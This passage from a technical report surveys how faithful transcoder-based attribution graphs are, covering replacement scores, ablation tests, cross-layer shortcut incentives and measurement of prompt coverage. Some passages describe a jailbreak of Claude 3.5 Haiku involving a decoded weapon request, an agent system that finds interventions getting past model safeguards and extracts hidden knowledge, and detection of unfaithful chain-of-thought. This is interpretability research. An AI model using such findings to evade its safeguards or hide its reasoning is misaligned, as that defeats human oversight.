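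Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model, training GPT-2 further so that its heads kept only 0.22% of their connections between tokens. Its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge then took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads, and analyzing one graph took minutes instead of hours. The drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model, not the original. They tested attribution graphs only on GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder for their 7-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute.

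Their results show how little the replacement score reflects attention. The CLTs for the original and retrained versions of GPT-2 both scored above 80%, even though an analyst would have to examine 16 times as many query-key pairs in the original version as in the retrained one to explain attention equally well.

### Whether any score includes attention

None of these methods was published with a completeness score that covers attention. Kamath and colleagues and Luger and colleagues give none, and neither does Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the page for the OpenMOSS graphs. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* still scored graphs in which transcoders replace only the MLPs.

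A graph that uses Lorsa could have error nodes for the attention outputs, and the existing scores could count them. The scores would then measure how well the graph accounts for the heads' outputs, but not for which positions the heads attend to. Neuronpedia lists the query-key pairs in a panel beside the graph, so a score computed from the graph's edges would probably leave them out.

A score that covered where attention heads attend would have to measure how much of each attention score comes from pairs of features and how much involves an error. Errors in either the query or the key would reduce the features' share. If features accounted for 80% of each, and the shares simply multiplied, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the attention score. Even a share close to 100% would not be enough if it covered only the position the head attended to most, because the attention pattern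 also depends on the scores of the other positions.

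## Whether the graph shows the model's own mechanism

Even a graph with no error nodes and a full account of attention would describe the replacement model, and the original model might reach the same output by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which put the same list in the same order by different methods. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the steps match. None of the figures covered so far measures it, so researchers test it separately, mostly by changing something inside the original model and checking whether the effect matches the graph's prediction.

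### Why matching outputs is not enough

Top-1 agreement and KL divergence compare only the final predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this a behavioural criterion. Two mechanisms that always give the same output in tests are equally faithful by this criterion, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original model.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B. One replacement model used transcoders. Another used the model's own neurons, with many of them silenced and a trained linear map applied to the result. The neuron version came closer to the original model's output probabilities, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. The two measures therefore rank these replacements in opposite orders, and neither can establish which one better describes the model's steps.

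For the same reason, the 98.7% agreement that Mao and colleagues report doesn't rule out poor transcoders, even if they measured it without correcting the errors. A replacement model could pick the right token while lacking a circuit that the original has.

Reconstruction error is a stricter test because it compares the two models at every layer. Olah argues that this limits how much their mechanisms can differ, since two sorting algorithms that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still compute a single layer differently, as Olah's toy model shows.

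The toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on random sparse lists recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this list and produces the entire output. The toy model has no such unit, but the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it uses one active feature instead of three.

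The shortcut gives the right answer on the repeated list, so the difference appears only when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature's activation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2, which equals 1 on the repeated list, and the feature adds this to each of the first three outputs. If the second number rises from 1 to 1.1, the correct outputs are 1, 1.1 and 1, but the transcoder gives 1.1 for all three.

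The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. When Olah added a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features stayed slightly off. Olah calls this result preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, where superposition probably blurs the Jacobian.

### What the exact match leaves open

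The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original model on the prompt it was built for, regardless of what the transcoder has learned, but this guarantee no longer holds if the input changes.

Write $f$ for an MLP and $g$ for its transcoder. If the input $x$ changes by $\delta$, the two models respond by

$$\underbrace{f(x+\delta) - f(x)}_{\text{original}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{g(x+\delta) - g(x)}_{\text{local replacement model}}.$$

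The error term is constant, so it cancels out of the second expression and leaves a result that depends entirely on the transcoder. A perturbation can therefore test faithfulness, although the unperturbed match cannot.

The perturbation also has to take place in the original model. Mazur and colleagues point out that an experiment in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, because they drew the graph from that model.

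### Ablating one feature at a time

Ameisen and colleagues ran the most direct test of their graphs on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph by removing its contribution from the original model, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The average Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features was 0.72.

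A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the pairs with more predicted influence always show larger effects, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A value of 0.72 is a good result. In the three examples that Ameisen and colleagues plot, few pairs have a large predicted influence but no effect, or a large effect but no predicted influence.

But comparing rankings doesn't test whether the sizes match. If a graph gave three pairs influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the measured effects were 1%, 2% and 90%, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The test also ignores direction, because influence has no sign and Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each effect. A graph could do well even if it mixed up which features activate each other and which suppress each other.

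### Which effects come for free

Part of the agreement also follows from how Ameisen and colleagues intervene. In constrained patching, they choose a range of layers, compute what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. After that range, the original model runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay as recorded.

In the earlier Dallas example, a Dallas feature contributes 2 to a Texas feature's total input of 2.9. If an analyst ablates the Dallas feature and ends the patched range where the Texas feature reads its input, that input must fall to 0.9. The experiment subtracts the same decoder vectors and takes the same dot products that produced the edge, so it checks only the arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are nearly forced to appear and come "for free".

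The effect one step later is more informative. For the "say Austin" features to weaken too, the original MLPs must respond to the missing Dallas signal by writing less of what the Texas features represent. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the MLPs might compute the Texas signal from something else, or other components might compensate.

The 0.72 correlation combines direct and indirect influence, so some of it probably reflects effects that the method guarantees. A correlation for pairs with no direct edge between them would be more informative, but Ameisen and colleagues don't report one.

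Ameisen and colleagues test knock-on effects in their case studies, though under favourable conditions. They usually change a whole supernode at once, try several layer ranges and keep the range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer, so they use negative multiples of the features' normal activation. In the "DAG" acronym example, reversing the single feature for "say a word with A in second place" barely affected the answer, but setting it to minus five times its normal value affected it much more. They suspect that they need such large changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, and they describe the validation as "very coarse".

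### Comparing whole responses

A broader test compares how the two models respond to the same disturbance, whether or not it lies on a path an analyst has chosen. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer research model and its local replacement model at one token position by changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, or adding a random vector. At each later layer, they compared how the activations had changed in each model. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test doesn't cover effects on where heads attend.

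One layer later, the change vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the vectors. If they had the same length, the squared error at that angle would be 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the reported figure. So after one layer, the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right but its direction noticeably wrong.

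After a disturbance, the local replacement model and the original model diverge over further layers. The error in the disturbance's direction grows gradually, while the error in its size can become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. The original model divides a larger vector by a larger number, which limits how much a disturbance can grow, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the number recorded before the disturbance.

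These results are in some tension with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. One likely reason is that the case studies only check whether a group of features pushes the answer in the predicted direction, at the best of several layer ranges. This is much easier than predicting the whole change in a model's activations ten layers later. A graph can therefore be right about its main path and still be a poor guide to the effects of an arbitrary change.

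### Copenhagen, Denmark and the missing step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) add a risk of misrepresenting the model's mechanism, because a feature that writes to many layers can replace several of the model's steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows a long chain of Copenhagen features that also activates a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through successive layers. The CLT collapses the chain into layer 1, so its graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this interaction, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

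They also defend the folding well. In many models the residual stream grows through the layers, and normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote relative to the total. To keep information readable, a model has to write it again at a larger size. A chain of seven Copenhagen features may just be this repetition, in which case an analyst loses little by reading it as one feature. Folding the chain also makes the graph easier to read.

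The defence works when a step only amplifies something already present, such as going from Copenhagen to Copenhagen, but not when it infers something new, such as going from Copenhagen to Denmark. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### A toy model with a known answer

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) argues that training encourages CLTs to skip such steps. Its evidence comes from a model whose weights the researchers set by hand so that they would know its true mechanism.

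Their model takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either +1 or −1. It decides whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*, which in logical notation is (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). It has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

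One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and *i* is 0. The answer always depends on the intermediate results, so the true circuit has two steps.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second layer read the intermediate results, as the original model's does. Given enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT replaced this two-step calculation with a sum of one-step lookups, using eight first-layer features and none in the second layer. Four of the features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The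 other four activated on inputs for which one of the pairs matched.

The two accounts predict different results if *e* is removed from the example above. In the original, the sum falls to 1 and the answer changes from true to false. In the CLT's account, the final answer doesn't depend on *e*, so removing it should change nothing. Yet the CLT has no reconstruction error, so its graphs would have no influence from error nodes and a replacement score of 1.

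### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The penalty for a CLT feature depends on its activation and on the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. If each decoder vector has norm 1, a feature that writes to two layers has a concatenated norm of √2, or about 1.41, while two single-layer features have norms that add up to 2. For nine layers, the corresponding figures are 3 and 9.

The tanh in Anthropic's penalty strengthens the effect, because additional decoder vectors add almost nothing to the penalty once a feature is strongly active. TopK transcoders limit only the number of active features, so additional decoder vectors carry no penalty. The researchers propose penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, which would raise the penalty for writing to nine layers from 3 to 9. Limiting each feature to a few nearby layers would also prevent the longest jumps and reduce the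 compute needed to train CLTs.

Lookups can replace calculation only up to a point, because they use up features quickly. Each pair in the toy model can differ in two ways, so two pairs have four combinations for which the answer is true, but ten pairs would have 1,024. Real language has far more combinations than any dictionary has features. The researchers accept that larger problems may force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. The toy model therefore shows that there is an incentive to skip those steps, but not how often CLTs skip them in practice.

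### Evidence from real language models

The paper describes its evidence from real models as preliminary. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the measured influence in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

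Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but harmless merging would produce a similar one. A CLT that did nothing but merge each chain of repeated features into the first feature in the chain would also shift its features towards the early layers.

A case study of the MIT software licence separates the two explanations better. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B continues with "sell". The per-layer graph shows two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other present-tense verbs in a list. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, so there the answer looks like a memorised lookup from the licence text.

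The verb features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts, so they aren't specific to the licence. Weakening them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results are reasonable evidence that the per-layer transcoder found a general pattern that the CLT missed.

However, the steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. The features are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so much of their effect on the output is direct, and direct effects are almost automatic. The researchers also concede that they don't know the true mechanism. The model may have memorised the passage, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoder would show an intermediate step that the model doesn't use.

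If a transcoder's shortcut gives the right answer on every input, the skipped step doesn't matter for predicting outputs. But people also use these graphs to find out whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, and a transcoder that replaces calculation with lookup makes a calculated answer look remembered.

### Addition and broken geometry

Two research methods have given different pictures of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence that models place numbers along a helix, a curve that winds around while moving forward. Distance along the helix represents a number's size, and the angle around it represents a remainder, such as the last digit. A model could then add two numbers by combining angles.

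Attribution graphs of addition show lookup features rather than a helix. One such feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. In their joint study of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. The training objective rewards preserving information but not the arrangement of points in space, so a transcoder can cover a smooth curve with many separate features without representing the curve as a whole.

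The lookup features are not simply an artefact, though. A feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues show that this prevents it from recognising a total in one step. Suppose a feature is to fire whenever two digits add up to 5. Its input before the threshold is a contribution $u$ from the first digit plus a contribution $v$ from the second, so

$$(u_1 + v_4) + (u_2 + v_3) = (u_1 + v_3) + (u_2 + v_4).$$

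If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left-hand side is above twice the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right is above the threshold. The feature must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Some intermediate step is necessary, and the original model's neurons face much the same constraint.

Interventions also support the claim that the model uses the lookup features. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the "6 plus 9" lookup features and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of the total's size mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 didn't quite fit this pattern, since the model answered 91 and not the 92 expected from 6 plus 6.

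Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity, which may resolve much of the conflict. If the model uses a helix and the transcoder approximates it accurately with many small pieces, the description could be faithful but needlessly complicated. An analyst would explain 36 + 59 correctly but miss the rule that covers every sum. If the pieces respond differently from the helix when the input changes, the description is also unfaithful. Nobody has yet shown which case applies to addition.

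Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* got a mixed result on a better-understood task. It trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and examined prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already traced this behaviour to neurons that raise the probability of years later than the one in the prompt and lower the probability of earlier ones.

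The CLT found many relevant features, but they were less tidy. One influential feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire selected all of these features using a single prompt, which made narrow ones likely. Combining many prompts might give a picture closer to the earlier one.

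### Perturbation tests on image models

Mazur and colleagues applied a similar ablation test to FLUX.1 schnell, the image-generating model in their DifFRACT study. The model processes the prompt and the picture in separate streams, and they used a transcoder for each stream at each layer they analysed. Each graph explains the activation of one target feature rather than the finished image.

For each of 86 targets, the researchers took the 30 most influential features in the graph, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29, which gives 870 pairs per graph. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention patterns change, which makes the test harder. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. On two other image models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion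 3.5 Medium, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58. The agreement Anthropic found (0.72) was therefore not limited to one language model or to CLTs, since these transcoders were per-layer. But the targets came from the researchers' own case studies, so they may be easier than average.

A correlation doesn't show whether a graph finds important features better than simpler methods do. Mazur and colleagues also tested this, using prompts such as "a white stop sign", which the model tends to draw in red. They suppressed the "red" feature and three others, varying the method for choosing those three. A person who didn't know which method they had used judged 240 images for each method.

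Features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82% of images. Features chosen because they tend to be active at the same time as the "red" feature did so in 77%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The features from the graph also destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images against 22%. So the graph helped, but choosing features by co-activation, which uses no information about the circuit, worked almost as well.

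### Do higher scores mean more faithful graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues measured both graph scores and responses to perturbations across dictionaries of different sizes. Larger dictionaries raised the replacement score, but the direction of the perturbation effects stayed about as accurate, with signs of getting slightly worse, and the error in their magnitude grew.

Cross-layer transcoders also had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, largely because their paths are shorter, but they were not clearly more faithful. Cosine similarity was broadly the same for both. The per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, although errors in the largest of them then built up slightly faster.

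The image results don't show the expected relationship either. Features supplied 84% of the quantity being explained in graphs for text targets and 46% in graphs for image targets, but the text graphs had the lower Spearman correlation. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to the largest effects, was nearly the same for both (0.74 and 0.77). Also, the percentages measure direct inputs to the target and are not replacement scores.

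The available evidence doesn't show that a higher replacement score goes with higher faithfulness. In Anthropic's comparison, the score rose while faithfulness stayed roughly level or fell. But that comparison is between transcoders, so it doesn't show whether, for a single transcoder, graphs with fewer error nodes predict interventions better. Researchers could test this by scoring a few hundred graphs, running the ablation test on each, and checking whether the two results are correlated. They would need to exclude pairs of features joined by a direct edge, since the method would confirm many of those whatever the score.

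## The share of prompts that yield a satisfying account

Most of the figures so far in this report are calculated, but prompt coverage depends on a person reading a graph and deciding whether it explains the answer. The figure usually quoted comes from a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs had given them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They added that the share is "difficult to quantify precisely".

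### What the one-quarter figure leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues offer the figure as a rough impression. They don't say how many prompts they used, how they chose them, who judged the graphs, or what a graph had to show to count as satisfying, so nobody can repeat the measurement from what they published.

The number of prompts limits how precise the figure can be. If it came from 10 successes in 40 attempts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 40%, assuming a random sample, which this almost certainly wasn't. A team that picked prompts simple enough for its method would get a higher rate than one that picked the behaviours that puzzled it most. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. An analyst who opens a graph, sees mostly error nodes and moves on after five minutes may not remember that prompt as an attempt.

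The standard is also vague. "Insight" is weaker than "account", since a graph can reveal one surprising step without explaining the answer. The people who built the method presumably also judged the graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues say they did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the discoveries in even their successful case studies "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". One of the studies they chose to publish concerns a jailbreak in which Haiku decodes a hidden request for weapon instructions, begins to comply, and then starts a new sentence with "However" and refuses. In the graph, "new sentence" features help to promote "However". When Lindsey and colleagues switched those features off and held attention fixed, Haiku mostly refused without the "However", which fits the graph. When they let attention respond,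 Haiku carried on complying. The features mattered mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph does not include.

The figure is a share of prompts, each of which analysts understood in part, so it does not mean that they understood a quarter of Haiku's computation.

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and argue that the best measure of a microscope is what people discover with it. They might therefore object to judging the method by its success rate. Their argument is a good reason to use the method, because a tool that works on a quarter of prompts can still reveal things nobody expected. But the success rate still matters for estimating how much of a model's behaviour people can explain, because failures count as much as discoveries for that purpose.

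Neither Anthropic nor any other group appears to have published a later success rate for human analysts on a general set of prompts.

### Two figures that are easy to confuse with it

The 50% top-1 agreement comes from a different model, the 18-layer research model, and involves no human judgement. The graph comes from the error-corrected version of the replacement model, so an analyst could fail to understand a graph for a passage where the replacement model and the original agree, or learn a lot from a passage where they don't.

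The other figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues' investigation of how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they investigated, features for a possible final word of the second line, such as "rabbit", were active before Haiku began writing that line. This figure measures only how often one kind of feature appeared in one kind of text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. If Haiku didn't plan a particular line, a graph with no planned word would be correct, so the other half of the poems are not necessarily all failures.

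### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues list six kinds of prompt on which their graphs give no insight.

| Kind of prompt | Why the graph doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The reasoning has no single crucial token | Each graph explains one output token, but the reasoning may run over sentences or paragraphs |
| Long prompts | The team had not scaled the method beyond about 100 tokens, and longer prompts can produce more complicated graphs |
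| Long internal chains of reasoning | Tracing loses information at each step, and the graph gets harder to read |
| Obscure names or disguised language | The transcoder is less likely to have the right features, so error nodes dominate |
| Questions about why the model did *not* do something | The graph leaves out inactive features |
| The answer copies an earlier word | The graph shows only an edge from that word to the output |

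The replacement score would identify only some of these failures. A prompt with an obscure name should score badly, because the influence starts at error nodes. A prompt whose answer copies an earlier word, like the Aunt Sally one, could score very well even if the analyst can't say why the model copied that word. Prompt coverage would count both as failures, which is the best reason to measure it alongside the scores.

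Extra work can sometimes produce a satisfying account of a prompt on the list. In the jailbreak, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why Haiku didn't refuse as soon as it had decoded the dangerous word. The graph for that token didn't show why. They compared it with graphs for other tokens and for a plain version of the request, and guessed that Haiku had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. They then activated a feature for the combined idea at that point, which could make Haiku refuse at once. Whether this prompt counts as a success depends on whether the rate measures what one graph reveals or what a skilled team can find with several graphs and some experiments.

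### Hours per graph

Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained user can pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Follow-up validation can take longer. They also say the raw graphs are not much use without their interactive interface, which takes time to learn.

These times cover only successes, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how long they spend on a prompt before giving up. If a failure takes as long as a success, a success rate of one in four means 4 to 8 hours of reading for each satisfying account. That is quick compared with starting a research project from scratch, which is their comparison, but far too slow for checking thousands of answers.

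### Programs that read the graphs

Several teams have tried to save that time by using software to group and label the features. Each defines success differently, and none defines it as producing a satisfying account.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, took the simplest approach. They gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of the features and asked it to sort them into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. They tested the program with Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It produced a supernode for the intermediate step on 97 questions. On two others, it missed the relevant features although they were in the graph, and on the last, the pruned graph didn't contain them.

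The 97% rate comes from a much easier test than the 25% rate, so the two can't be compared directly. Researchers already knew that this kind of prompt works and which step to look for, and finding that step was enough to count as success. GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and the model's top three predictions, and it could presumably link Dallas to Texas on its own, so it may have formed a Texas group too readily. The groups did affect the answer, since suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activation raised it. On arithmetic prompts, though, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had identified.

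They also compared their supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 83% for automated groups of roughly similar size. This test measures whether the features in a group belong together, not whether the group plays the role an analyst would give it. Randomly formed groups scored 22%, above the 10% expected from guessing, so a score above chance does not show that a group is meaningful.

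*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores descriptions of neuron groups by how well they predict the groups' behavior. Its program works on the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. For each group, it records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the group's activity and how much the group contributed to each candidate output. One language model describes the pattern, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the reconstructed and recorded numbers.

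On the capitals task, automated descriptions and human labels predicted which words activate a group about equally well (0.77 and 0.78), but the automated descriptions better predicted the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). Arora and colleagues generated several candidate descriptions for each group and kept the best, an advantage the human labels may not have had. Still, testing a description's predictions is more demanding than asking whether it sounds right, because a vague description will predict activations and effects poorly.

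Birardi and Paulo set the stricter condition that the labels should let them change the model's answer. Their program uses a technique they call probe prompting, which labels a feature according to when it fires on a few related prompts. To test the labels, they extended the swaps from their Dallas experiment to every pair of states and to three other kinds of question.

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
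|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features matched the labelled ones in number and distribution across layers, so the labels clearly pick out something real. The test for success was lenient, however. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups, searched for a better amplification strength if the default failed, and counted the swap as a success if any attempt worked. They gave the random features fewer chances, taking the best result from three random sets with the same search for a better strength, but a few more attempts would be unlikely to close the gap between 72.8% and 0.7%.

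*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from labelling. It presents a system of AI agents that moves through a model's attribution graph to answer questions about the model, such as whether a prediction depends on an irrelevant cue. The paper tests the system on three tasks: spotting such cues, extracting knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, and finding interventions that get past a model's safeguards. Success meant matching or beating methods designed for each task that don't use the graph, and the system did so on all three.

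This is closer to what people want from interpretability than a well-labelled diagram. But an agent can complete a task with a very incomplete account of the mechanism, and its other tools, such as the ability to steer features, could account for some of its success. Giving the same agents only the other tools would show how much the graph adds.

### Predicting errors without an account

A graph may also be useful when nobody understands it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a graph's shape reveals that a model has made a mistake. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step, labelled each step correct or incorrect, and drew a graph for each one. They computed summary statistics from each pruned graph, such as the number of active features, how influence was spread among them, and how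 densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong, a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Circuit-based classifier | Best other method |
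|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School maths word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

Graphs therefore contain information about errors that the other methods missed. The classifier's inputs include the model's confidence in its output, which can be measured without a graph, but methods based on confidence alone did much worse.

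The classifier is less impressive as a practical detector. If set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. It also transfers badly. After training on arithmetic, it scored only 57.0% on word problems, below a simple method that needs no training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of error differ between tasks. They did correct some faulty steps by intervening on individual features, so at least some of the signs have a causal role. They say the method takes too much computation for everyday checking.

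In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Tracing a full set of graphs for a long piece of reasoning would take too much computation, so their method selects a few informative tokens in each sentence and traces a small graph from them. It then compares the sequence of graphs with a representation of the written sentences and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. They report better detection than existing methods on four datasets.

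Automatic token selection partly addresses the first failure in Anthropic's list, the lack of a single crucial token. But the datasets' labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, not on knowledge of what the model did internally. A high score means that the program's output matches those labels.

Neither method produces an explanation a person could call satisfying, so neither would raise prompt coverage. For example, a classifier might learn that wrong steps tend to have more scattered influence without anyone finding out what went wrong.

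### How to measure the rate properly

To measure this share properly, researchers would fix a list of prompts before drawing any graphs and count every prompt on it, including those an analyst abandons. The list also has to specify which output token to explain. Choosing tokens by hand would reintroduce selection bias, but choosing them purely at random would produce many commas and word endings, which are easy to predict and dull to explain. A reasonable compromise is to choose at random among tokens that the model predicted with less than, say, 80% confidence.

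The standard for a satisfying account should be written down. It should require analysts to decide between rival explanations. For the Dallas prompt, these are a memorised link and a two-step inference, and "both" is an acceptable answer if the evidence supports it. The standard should not require an intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, because sometimes the model has simply memorised the answer, and a correct account would then include no such step. Analysts should also have to trace the main path back to the prompt without relying on error nodes. They should have a fixed time limit, perhaps two hours, because otherwise the rate would depend partly on how long they were willing to keep trying.

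The analyst should then use each account to make predictions about the original model, and write them down before anyone runs the experiment. For example, the analyst might predict that replacing the Texas features with California features will change the answer to Sacramento. Predictions about the final answer are the most useful, because the intervention method guarantees some of the effects on intermediate features.

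Many such predictions are easy to guess without a graph. Anyone who knows some geography could propose the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues believe that their graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this judgment subjective. A control group could test it by writing accounts from only the prompt and the answer. If accounts based on graphs passed on 35% of prompts and guesses passed on 20%, the graphs would have added 15 percentage points.

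Two raters should judge each account, and neither should be one of the analysts or know which method or transcoder produced it. Their raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who each approved a random quarter of the accounts would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Including some sham graphs with shuffled feature labels would also help. If raters found analysts' accounts of these graphs satisfying, some of the successes on real graphs would probably be false too. Such errors can distort the rate. If the true rate were 25%, raters who wrongly approved 10% of the failures and wrongly rejected 10% of the successes would report 30%.

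The sample size depends on what the rate is for. With 200 randomly chosen prompts and a rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.06,$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a quarter from a half, but detecting progress takes more. To compare two rounds with different prompts, the number needed in each round is

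$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 25% to 35%, the formula gives about 330 prompts per round. With only 200 per round, researchers would miss such a rise about 40% of the time.

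Reading 330 graphs at one to two hours each would take 330 to 660 hours, or roughly two to four months of full-time work for one analyst. Validation, the control group and the raters would add to that. The time required probably explains why nobody has done it.

Using the same prompts in both rounds would reduce the number needed, because only prompts whose result changes affect the comparison. If 14% of prompts went from failure to success and 4% went the other way, again a rise of 10 points, about 140 prompts would be enough. The second round would need new analysts, since the first group would remember the answers, and the method's developers would have to avoid seeing the list of prompts.

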